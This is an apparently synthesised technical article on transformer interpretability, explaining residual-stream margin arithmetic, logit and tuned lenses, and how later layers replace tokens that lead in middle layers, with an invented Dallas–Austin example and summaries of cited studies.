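# How later transformer layers strengthen, erase or redirect a token that leads in the middle of the network

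## How a transformer builds its next token layer by layer

A transformer language model, such as GPT-2, Llama or Qwen, reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. The text passes through a series of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 36 in Qwen3-4B, and each layer updates a vector of numbers by adding to it. The model converts this vector into probabilities only after the last layer, but a researcher can convert it earlier, such as after layer 6 or layer 20, to see which token ranks first at that point.

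The token that leads in the middle layers may not be the one the model finally produces. Later layers may strengthen it by raising its score, erase it by cancelling whatever supported it, or redirect it by using it to promote a different token. All three outcomes follow from simple arithmetic, and most disputes about what middle layers represent depend on which term an experiment measures.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

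The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). Each token occupies one position. The model keeps a separate vector for each position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small, and starts each vector from an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this vector and the way of thinking that goes with it. Every block takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. Below, a "write" means the vector that a block, or a single part of a block, adds to the stream.

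Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head does the same four things for a given position:

1. It compares a query vector from that position with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones.
2. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one.
3. It takes the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions.
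4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the output to the position's vector.

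With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at one position, $A_k$ for the attention write of layer $k$ and $F_k$ for its MLP write, the whole stack comes to a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, obtain by unrolling the layers one by one:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (A_k + F_k)$$

In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP runs after the attention block's output has been added to the residual stream. In both designs, the layer's output is its input plus the outputs of the two blocks.

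Blocks can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer erases it by adding its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this routinely. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they would subtract what they respond to.

The model predicts the next token only from the residual stream at the last position. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the last position is that of the word "is". Anything that early layers compute at the position of "Dallas" can affect the prediction only after attention heads move it to the position of "is".

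### From the residual stream to a probability

After the last layer the model applies one more normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Many recent models use RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\gamma$ is a learned gain for each entry, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries first and adds a learned bias $\beta$ at the end.

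The unembedding matrix then turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. The logit of token $a$ is the inner product of the normalised vector with $u_a$, the part of the unembedding that belongs to $a$. Softmax converts logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities, so a single logit is not very informative by itself. The useful quantity is the margin, which is one token's logit minus a rival's. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that the margin is convenient because it equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities and is a projection of the vector onto a single direction, $u_a - u_b$.

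A margin also converts directly into odds, since $p_a / p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from GPT-2 Small. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2 per cent and "have" 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 22. The margin is 3.1, and $e^{3.1}$ is about 22. The model strongly favours the grammatical verb but gives both words a low probability, which shows that a large margin over one rival does not make a token likely.

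### Reading the vector before the last layer

The final normalisation and unembedding accept any vector of the right length, so a researcher can apply them to the residual stream from layer 20, for example, and get a logit for every token. Ranking the tokens by logit gives the intermediate token preference at that layer. The simplest version of this method, the logit lens, uses the model's final normalisation and unembedding unchanged. Other lenses first apply a map fitted to each layer.

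*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming nothing more enters the residual stream. This prediction is counterfactual. The model never applies its unembedding at layer 20, and later blocks receive the vector as input, not the ranking. Barez and colleagues add that a middle layer may hold its information in a format that the unembedding doesn't fit, so the reading can be poor even when the vector contains a lot of information.

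Here, "preference" is a technical term for a ranking under an early readout, and it does not imply that the model's output is already fixed.

### The margin equation

Take two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and fold the gain of the final normalisation into the direction that separates them: $w = \gamma \odot (u_a - u_b)$. For a model with RMSNorm, let

$$D_\ell = w \cdot h_\ell$$

be the margin at layer $\ell$ before division by the scale $\rho$. Since the residual stream is a sum and a projection is linear, the final value follows at once:

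$$D_L = D_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w \cdot (A_k + F_k)$$

The undivided margin at the end is the undivided margin at layer $\ell$ plus what every later write contributes along $w$. Suppose $a$ leads $b$ at layer $\ell$, so that $D_\ell$ is positive. Then $a$ finishes ahead of $b$ exactly when

$$\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w \cdot (A_k + F_k) > -D_\ell$$

Only the total of the layers' contributions determines whether token $a$ finishes ahead, so $a$ can fall behind at layer 25 and recover by layer 30, and large contributions from two later layers can cancel. To stay first, $a$ has to satisfy the inequality against every other token in the vocabulary, each with its own direction $w$. A large lead over the runner-up at layer $\ell$ therefore does not guarantee that $a$ will stay ahead of a token that ranked 400th there.

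The equation is an identity, so an experiment can only test whether the contributions were calculated correctly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) ran this test on Qwen3-4B. Its prompts list sentences with made-up labels ("foo" for pleasant ones, "bar" for complaints) and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The paper added up the contributions of all heads and MLPs and compared the total with the model's margin between the two labels. The mean error was 0.045 nats (the unit for margins in natural logarithms). In a worked case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to within 0.04 of the exact margin of 4.31.

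In Gao and Gao's results on prompts with twelve examples, the correct label led by 0.68 nats on average. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in the nine layers before those added +0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats. At least on this task, the lead was the sum of many small contributions, most of them late.

#### What the final normalisation changes

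The model's actual margin is $D_L / \rho_L$, and an early readout gives $D_\ell / \rho_\ell$. With RMSNorm, the scale $\rho$ is one positive number for the whole vector, so dividing by it changes the model's confidence but not which token leads. For example, logits of 3, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the scale doubles the logits to 6, 4 and 2 and raises the leader's probability to 0.87, while doubling the original scale lowers it to 0.51.

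Some neurons appear to act mainly by changing this scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied last-layer neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models. They found a few whose writes are large but lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly nothing. Such a write adds almost nothing along any $w$, but it makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and every margin shrinks together. The model becomes less confident, but its top token rarely changes.

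The scale also complicates comparisons between layers. Rewriting the equation in terms of the margins that a lens would report gives

$$\frac{D_L}{\rho_L} = \frac{\rho_\ell}{\rho_L}\cdot\frac{D_\ell}{\rho_\ell} + \frac{1}{\rho_L}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w \cdot (A_k + F_k)$$

If the residual stream doubles in size between layer $\ell$ and the end, an early margin of 1 contributes only 0.5 to the margin at the output. Such growth is plausible. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) measured MLP writes in 11 models and found that their size grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. A lead that looks large in the middle of the network may therefore be small compared with what later layers write.

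LayerNorm subtracts the average and adds a bias $\beta$. The subtraction is linear, so researchers can absorb it into the neighbouring weights, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains. The bias adds a constant offset $c = \beta \cdot (u_a - u_b)$ to the margin of $a$ over $b$, the same at every layer and for every prompt. Because the model adds the bias after dividing by LayerNorm's scale $\sigma$, the full margin is $D/\sigma + c$. A change of scale alone can therefore swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

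### An invented example

Completing the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers have run experiments on prompts like this one, but the numbers here are made up to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Assume that only three tokens matter and the normalisation scale is the same in the middle of the network and at the end.

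| Later writes | Logits (Texas, Austin, Houston) | Probabilities | Texas over Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the middle-layer reading | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | +1 |
| Strengthen: Texas +2 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | +3 |
| Erase: Texas −3 | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | −2 |
| Redirect: Austin +4 | 3, 6, 1 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.01 | −3 |

Texas leads Austin by 1 in the middle, so it survives if later writes add more than −1 to that margin. Strengthening adds 2.

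In the erase case, later layers subtract 3 from the score for Texas. Nothing promoted Austin, but it comes out first at 0.67 because it was second. If Houston had been second, the same erasure would have produced Houston.

In the redirect case, a later block reads the Texas information in the residual stream and adds 4 to Austin's logit, which raises Austin's probability to 0.95. The logit of Texas stays at 3, but its probability drops from 0.67 to 0.05 because softmax probabilities must sum to 1.

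The two rankings, Texas first in the middle and Austin first at the end, don't distinguish erasure from redirection. Probabilities don't either, since Texas falls and Austin rises in both cases. A better test is Austin's margin over a token that neither process changes, such as Houston. That margin stays at +1 under erasure and rises from +1 to +5 under redirection. In a real model with tens of thousands of tokens, finding a reference token that the later layers leave unchanged takes some care.

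Logits measure only what a block wrote, so even that comparison can't show what the block read. A block could add 4 to Austin's logit by reading "Dallas" directly from an earlier position, without using Texas, and every number in the last row would be the same.

### Direct and indirect effects

A write can reach the output by two kinds of route. It stays in the residual stream and the unembedding reads it at the end, which is its direct effect. Later blocks also read it and change their own writes in response, which is its indirect effect. If a change $\delta$ enters the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the undivided final margin changes by

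$$\Delta D_L = w \cdot \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w \cdot (\Delta A_k + \Delta F_k)$$

The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. A write at any position except the last has no direct effect on the next token, because the model predicts that token by applying the unembedding only at the last position.

A write's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose that in the redirect case an earlier layer supplied 2 of the 3 points on Texas, and that without this write the later block would have added nothing to Austin. Removing the write changes the final logits to 1 for Texas, 2 for Austin and 1 for Houston, and lowers Austin's probability from 0.95 to 0.58. The write therefore added 2 to Texas directly and 4 to Austin indirectly, for a net effect of 2 in Austin's favour over Texas. A table of direct contributions would leave out the 4 points for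 Austin, so it would list the write as evidence against Austin.

Gao and Gao measured such a split in Qwen3-4B. They selected twenty upper-layer heads that collect label information at the last position. In each prompt, they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept its label. They then copied the heads' outputs from the run on the altered prompt into the run on the original. With rare words as labels, this changed the margin by −1.08 nats, compared with −1.80 when they switched the whole prompt.

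To separate the routes, they repeated the copy but froze the inputs of all attention heads in the last six layers at their original values. The effect shrank to −0.81. It shrank to −0.39 when they also froze the inputs of the MLPs in those layers. So about a quarter of the heads' influence passed through later attention, about 40 per cent passed through later MLPs, and a little over a third went straight to the logits.

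The results were similar in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, freezing the late layers did not reduce the effect, so its heads seem to affect the logits directly. Even for the same task, then, models differ in how much of a mid-layer write's influence is indirect.

Papers define "direct effect" differently depending on how they treat the final normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues keep the normalisation scale fixed, while Baroni and colleagues subtract a head's write from the final vector and let the scale adjust. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences, Baroni and colleagues compared their measure with direct logit attribution, the common shortcut that projects a write onto the unembedding at the original scale. The shortcut was off by 49 per cent of the average effect size. The error was zero in a version of GPT-2 Small that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm.

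The 49 per cent figure concerns the size of effects on the logit of one correct token. Under RMSNorm, a change of scale alters the size of a margin between tokens but not its sign. Shares of a margin accurately describe contributions at the observed scale, but they are a less reliable guide to what would happen if a write were removed, even before counting indirect effects.

### Present, preferred and used

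An early readout applies the unembedding to the residual stream, and the unembedding gives some directions more weight than others. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings each mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, so layers can use the rest to pass information to one another. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found directions that the unembedding almost ignores, but only about a dozen out of 768. The unembedding gives little weight to many other directions, so the residual stream can hold a fact there that barely changes any token's logit.

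A layer can therefore contain information without favoring the matching token. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which reads hidden computation through the unembedding. The method cannot detect information in directions orthogonal to the vocabulary projection or information that exists only in the attention patterns.

Lad and colleagues report that a whole stretch of the network fits this description. They applied the logit lens after every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, and in the early-to-middle layers the readout made very little progress towards the final prediction. Earlier studies they draw on had found classifiers getting much better at recovering facts about places and dates from those same layers. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between the stages they identify fuzzy.

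*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a starker case. In Llama-3.1-8B, a nonlinear classifier recovered a country's capital from layer 2 of 32 with a score of 0.396, while the logit lens scored 0.056. However, a flexible classifier that receives a vector for "France" might learn to produce "Paris" by itself, a worry that Barez and colleagues raise about complex classifiers in general. The classifier beat a control by 0.27, so fitting noise is unlikely to explain the whole score, but this is weaker evidence that the model has already looked up the capital at layer 2.

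A layer's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Three standard methods help test whether information is present and whether the model uses it. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a given fact from a layer's activations, to test whether the fact is present. An ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, and runs the rest of the model to test whether the model's output depends on that component. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it carries what makes the two outputs differ.

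Probes can recover information that does not affect a model's prediction and miss information that does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions that covered the objects, but patching those positions flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from such positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. These models process images and perform a narrow task, so the pattern by depth may not carry over to text.

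*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single layer. It splits activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned directions. It then compares features that only the probe uses with features that both the probe and the model use. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features.

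A token's lead at one layer doesn't show that later layers use it, any more than its presence in the residual stream does. *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a tool for decoding and editing the residual stream, warns that a grid of decoded words only shows what each vector decodes to. If "Texas" tops the readout at layer 20, it scores higher than every other token at that layer. A later block may read the direction that produces this lead, or it may get what it needs from another direction or another position.

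A null result from an intervention is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that when removing information leaves the output unchanged, the model may still have been using it, because a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour. Patching avoids part of that problem by inserting a specific alternative and checking whether the output changes to match. For the invented prompt, a useful experiment would replace the Texas information at layer 20 with the corresponding information for California and leave "Dallas" in place. An answer of Sacramento would mean that the later layers had used the inserted information.

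## What layer-by-layer readings show: early guesses that later layers replace

The token that ranks first in a model's early layers is usually not the one the model outputs. Results from the two standard methods for reading middle layers, the logit lens and the tuned lens, both support this. The results differ on which tokens lead early and how soon the final token takes over, because the logit lens leaves out everything later layers will add, while the tuned lens partly accounts for it.

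### The logit lens

The method comes from a blog post about GPT-2. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the model's own readout to the output of layer after layer in the largest GPT-2, which has 48:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The formula requires no training. It sets every later write in the margin equation to zero.

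The early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an aut", the early leader was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive" to make "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the early leader was "million". The model's final prediction was a comma, although the text continued with "billion". Some very early layers gave nonsense such as "Garland".

Other tokens ranked high only in the last few layers. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low before those layers. The information needed to copy it was available at an earlier position, but the readout at the last position did not show it.

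The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They also found that the lens was biased towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own average output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore lead at some layer because the lens favours it on every prompt.

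### The tuned lens

To correct these errors, Belrose and colleagues added a learned map for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(T_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the later writes. The matrix $T_\ell$ translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $T_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

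$$\min_{T_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_{\ell,v}}\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't push it to learn facts that the model lacks. Its predictions are much less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output at every depth.

This objective also limits what a reading means. A tuned lens estimates the model's final output rather than how far the computation has got. Because of its constant $b_\ell$, the reading at layer $\ell$ includes writes that later layers have yet to make. The matrix can also use correlations in the training text. If a direction associated with Texas usually came before a final answer of "Austin", the matrix could put "Austin" first before any layer had worked it out.

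Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on features that matter to the model. They found the residual-stream directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too. The test concerns directions in general, so it doesn't show that later layers use whichever token the lens ranks first.

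### Frequent words as first guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues cut English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and had GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B predict the next token. They used tuned lenses to record each model's top token at every layer. They also sorted the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

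In Pythia-6.9B, those ten tokens ranked first at layer 1 on more than 75 per cent of prompts, but they made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first on about 10 per cent of prompts in the early layers and far more often by the end. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, early layers have little context, so they favour common words, which later layers replace with words that fit.

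Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the tokens that led in early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the final token differed from the layer 1 leader almost 80 per cent of the time when that leader was one of the ten most frequent tokens, and almost every time when it was outside the top 1,000.

Because the tuned lens is trained, it could itself have created the preference for frequent words. Gupta and colleagues first compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's output. The two matched closely, so the lens was not giving common words extra weight overall. They then trained new lenses with a loss that counted "the" a thousand times less. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

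These checks make a simple training bias unlikely, but they don't rule out another explanation. If a layer's vector held no information about the next token, the lens would minimize the KL objective by always giving the average of the model's final distributions, whose top token is a very common word. Such a lens would pass the first check perfectly. "The" could therefore lead at layer 1 because the vector there promotes it, or because the vector holds little information about the next token and the lens defaults to the average through $b_\ell$. In the second case, later layers would have no early "the" to erase. Reading the constant $b_\ell$ by itself would help distinguish these cases.

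The same ambiguity affects a related finding by Gupta and colleagues. When a model's final token was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that ranks "the" first on most prompts will seem to show an early prediction whenever "the" is also the final token. Measuring the last time a token enters the top ranks, instead of the first, reduces this problem, and determiners still came before the other word types.

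The results for multi-token facts are harder to explain by word frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. "City", for example, is much easier to predict once "New York" is in the prompt.

### From many candidates to one

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted tuned lenses to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of text. Each lens changes the residual stream most strongly along a limited set of directions, and the researchers measured how much these directions overlap from one layer to the next. The overlap rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level through the middle and fell towards the end. The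 researchers used the two bends in this curve to divide each model into three phases.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Final token ranks first under the trained lens | Final token ranks first under the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding candidates | 20% | from about 20% to 35% of positions | about 1% |
| Choosing among them | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Convergence on the output | 21% | above 56% | 30–50% |

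At the first layer, the final token already ranked first at about 20 per cent of positions in the paper's two 32-billion-parameter examples, and at 28–33 per cent in its general results. In the general results, it was about twice as likely to be in the top five as in first place, so it was in the top five at more than half of all positions. Its advantage over the other tokens then grew gradually through all three phases.

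The extra layers in deeper models went mostly to the middle phase, which grew by about 0.9 layers per added layer in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in OLMo2, while the last phase barely changed in length. In the last phase, the writes became up to ten times larger, were concentrated on fewer directions, and came mainly from the MLPs.

Lombardo and colleagues interpret this to mean that models produce candidates early, select among them through most of their layers, and then output the winner. They note that their evidence is correlational. The phase boundaries come from the lenses' learned weights, so they show where the translation to the output changes. The account of what the model does in each phase is an interpretation of those changes.

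Gupta and colleagues found a comparable sequence on tasks with a fixed set of answers. The valid options (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and their order then kept changing. In Pythia-6.9B, the leader switched repeatedly on multiple-choice questions, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment questions, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

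### Do harder questions take more layers?

If middle layers choose among candidates, the choice might take more layers when the question is harder. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short family stories. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. Every answer is a single token, such as "daughter", so all the computation at the last position happens in one pass through the layers.

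They gave 100 stories of each length to models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to measure how close each layer's representation was to a directly readable answer, not what later layers would turn that representation into.

In every model, words for family relations held most of the probability from about two-thirds of the way through the network onward. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, but in several of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the rise began several layers earlier for short stories.

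The researchers also used activation patching to see when information moved between positions. They changed one relation in a story, restored the original vector at one position and layer, and measured how far the original prediction recovered. When the story was long, models passed a relation on to later positions at earlier layers. Harder questions therefore changed how the models used their depth, partly by making them start sooner.

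The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models fully retrained on 1,000 stories. In these models, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger versions. But the retraining destroyed their general ability to model language, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models retrained with only small changes to their attention blocks could still model language and handle longer stories, but they solved stories of all lengths at similar depths. The evidence for adaptive depth in ordinary pretrained models is therefore limited to some of the larger ones.

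The last layers did not always strengthen the answer. In almost all the models, the total probability on family words dipped near the end, and the distribution became more spread out. Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme case. On ten-step stories, the logit lens ranked the right answer first up to half the time in middle layers but only 10 per cent of the time at the output, where a blank line often ranked first instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was partly responsible, since this model was trained for a different one.

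### When the leader stops changing

A token "saturates" at the layer where it takes first place and keeps it through to the output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines both saturation and the opposite event, in which the top token loses first place. For example, if an MLP's update changes the ranking from "cow, cat, dog" to "dog, cat, cow" and "dog" stays first from then on, "dog" has saturated and "cow" has lost first place.

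They measured how much the ten largest neuron writes in the MLP added to the logit of each such token. In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that took the lead for good gained 1.3 per write on average, and the largest single gain averaged 8.5. Tokens that lost the lead changed by only 0.1 per write on average, with gains and losses of similar size. A 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia showed a similar but smaller contrast. This suggests that early leaders are overtaken mostly because other tokens' logits increase, as "Austin" overtook "Texas" in the redirect case of the invented example, and not because MLPs lower the leaders' own logits.

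The two averages come from different events, though, so they don't show how much the new leading token gained when it replaced a particular old one. They also leave out attention and can't show whether the MLP used the old leading token to produce the new one. The pattern changed in the last few layers, where some neurons pushed strongly against the leading token.

Saturation, the point at which the final prediction takes the lead for good, often comes late. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 Small and read them with the logit lens. Saturation came at layer 9.2 on average, and only at the last layer for 39 per cent of positions. The layer varies widely between prompts. In the 12-layer model examined in *Darkness Visible* (2026), "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer, "moon" overtook "planet" at the second-to-last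 layer, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, took the lead only at the last.

After saturation the top token no longer changes, by definition, but later layers can still change the margins and the order of the other tokens. In the "Lincoln" example, the last MLP slightly lowered the model's confidence. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) tracked the runners-up in GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text, using only cases where the top token had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers. On average, the top five tokens settled in order of rank. In one example, "toy" settled at layer 44, "ball" at 45 and "ribbon" at 46.

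They propose that the model works on one rank at a time and moves to the next when it has finished. To test this, they took two positions where the model's final prediction was "artist", one saturating at layer 25 and the other at layer 40. They copied the output of layer 25 from the first position into the second, and "artist" then led there from layer 26 onwards. Copies from layers before saturation almost never had this effect. But copying a whole vector also copies the lead "artist" already has, so the result could occur without a separate signal that triggers the move to the next rank.

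The order also appeared for the first four tokens in a GPT2-XL with random, untrained weights. This may be partly because the highest of many scores tend to lie further apart than those just below them, so a small change can swap the fourth and fifth tokens more easily than the first and second. Still, how early a runner-up settles in the trained model does seem to carry some information. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32 per cent of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 per cent of the time if the last layer decided it.

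### Coordinates that drift between layers

All of these readings assume that a direction means the same thing in every layer, or that a learned map can correct for any difference. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the logit lens would then fail. Belrose and colleagues found evidence of a gradual shift in Pythia-12B. The pattern of variation in the residual stream was less similar between layers that were further apart, and in many cases it changed sharply at the last layer.

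In the models Oskin measured, the directions that represented concepts rotated by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next, mostly together, with little change in the angles between them. Through most of the network, the outputs of both attention and MLPs were nearly at right angles to the direction of the final prediction. The MLP outputs turned towards that direction over the last four layers, but the attention outputs never did.

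Oskin found that late MLPs added the answer as new content, rather than rotating an answer that was already present into a readable direction. Over layers 8 to 11, when most answers appeared, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38 per cent of the change, and the residual stream grew by a factor of 1.74, which a rotation cannot cause. If larger models work the same way, the logit lens correctly shows the answer appearing late, and a tuned lens that finds it earlier is predicting it from the information later layers use to produce it. Reading a single layer cannot show whether the answer is already present or only predictable, because the vector is the same in both cases.

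The current word can also be mistaken for an early guess about the next one. Gemma-2-2B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early layer that still resembles the input embedding decodes to the current word. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to this model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early layers mostly gave the current token, and the next token overtook it only at around layer 17 of 26. Many readings in between made no sense. At the word "musical" in one passage, "musical" stayed on top through layer 20, and then "instrument" replaced it. A count of replaced guesses would include this case, even though "musical" was left over from the input.

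### Which findings depend on the lens

Later layers often replace the early leading token under both kinds of lens. At layer 1, the leading token differs from the model's final prediction at about 99 per cent of positions under the logit lens and at two-thirds or more under the trained lenses of Lombardo and colleagues.

Which tokens lead in the early layers depends on the lens and the model. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their count with the logit lens, the result reversed, and tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers, since a nearly random readout would usually produce one of the tens of thousands of rarer tokens. That explanation is plausible, but the logit lens's failure would not show that early layers promote common words.

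The layer at which a token emerges also depends on the lens, so the lens needs to be named. *Darkness Visible* compared both lenses on 204,800 tokens. At the seventh of 12 layers, about halfway through the network, the correct next token ranked first 10.8 per cent of the time under the logit lens and 19 per cent under the tuned lens. The two figures matched only at the last layer, at 39 per cent. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first in at least one layer at 47 per cent of positions, so at about 8 per cent of positions it led at an earlier layer but not at the last.

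The later reading can be the more useful one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested how well each lens predicts the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector most raises the probability of a chosen answer. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, and the tuned lens did so for one. For analogies, the logit lens correctly picked layer 24, while the tuned lens picked layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8 per cent of the effect it had at layer 24. The logit lens may do better here because an added vector affects the output partly through the same unembedding that the lens applies.

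Showing whether the model uses the leading token takes an intervention, which neither lens provides. Of the findings above, the two-stage pattern on fixed-answer tasks has the best support from interventions. Gupta and colleagues copied the last position's vector from a sentiment question into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D when the vector was copied in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied in later layers. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown the valid options filling the top ranks.

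GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B gave similar matches, but Llama3-8B did not. This was partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top in its middle layers. The copied vector thus carries the set of possible answers by mid-network. Since the experiment copies the whole vector, it can't show whether later layers use the leading option in particular.

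## Middle-layer words that were never candidates for the output

A word that leads in the middle layers and then disappears may name something the model uses to reach its answer, such as "Texas" when the model goes from "Dallas" to the state capital, "Austin". When another word overtakes it in later layers, the model has not necessarily changed its prediction of the next token.

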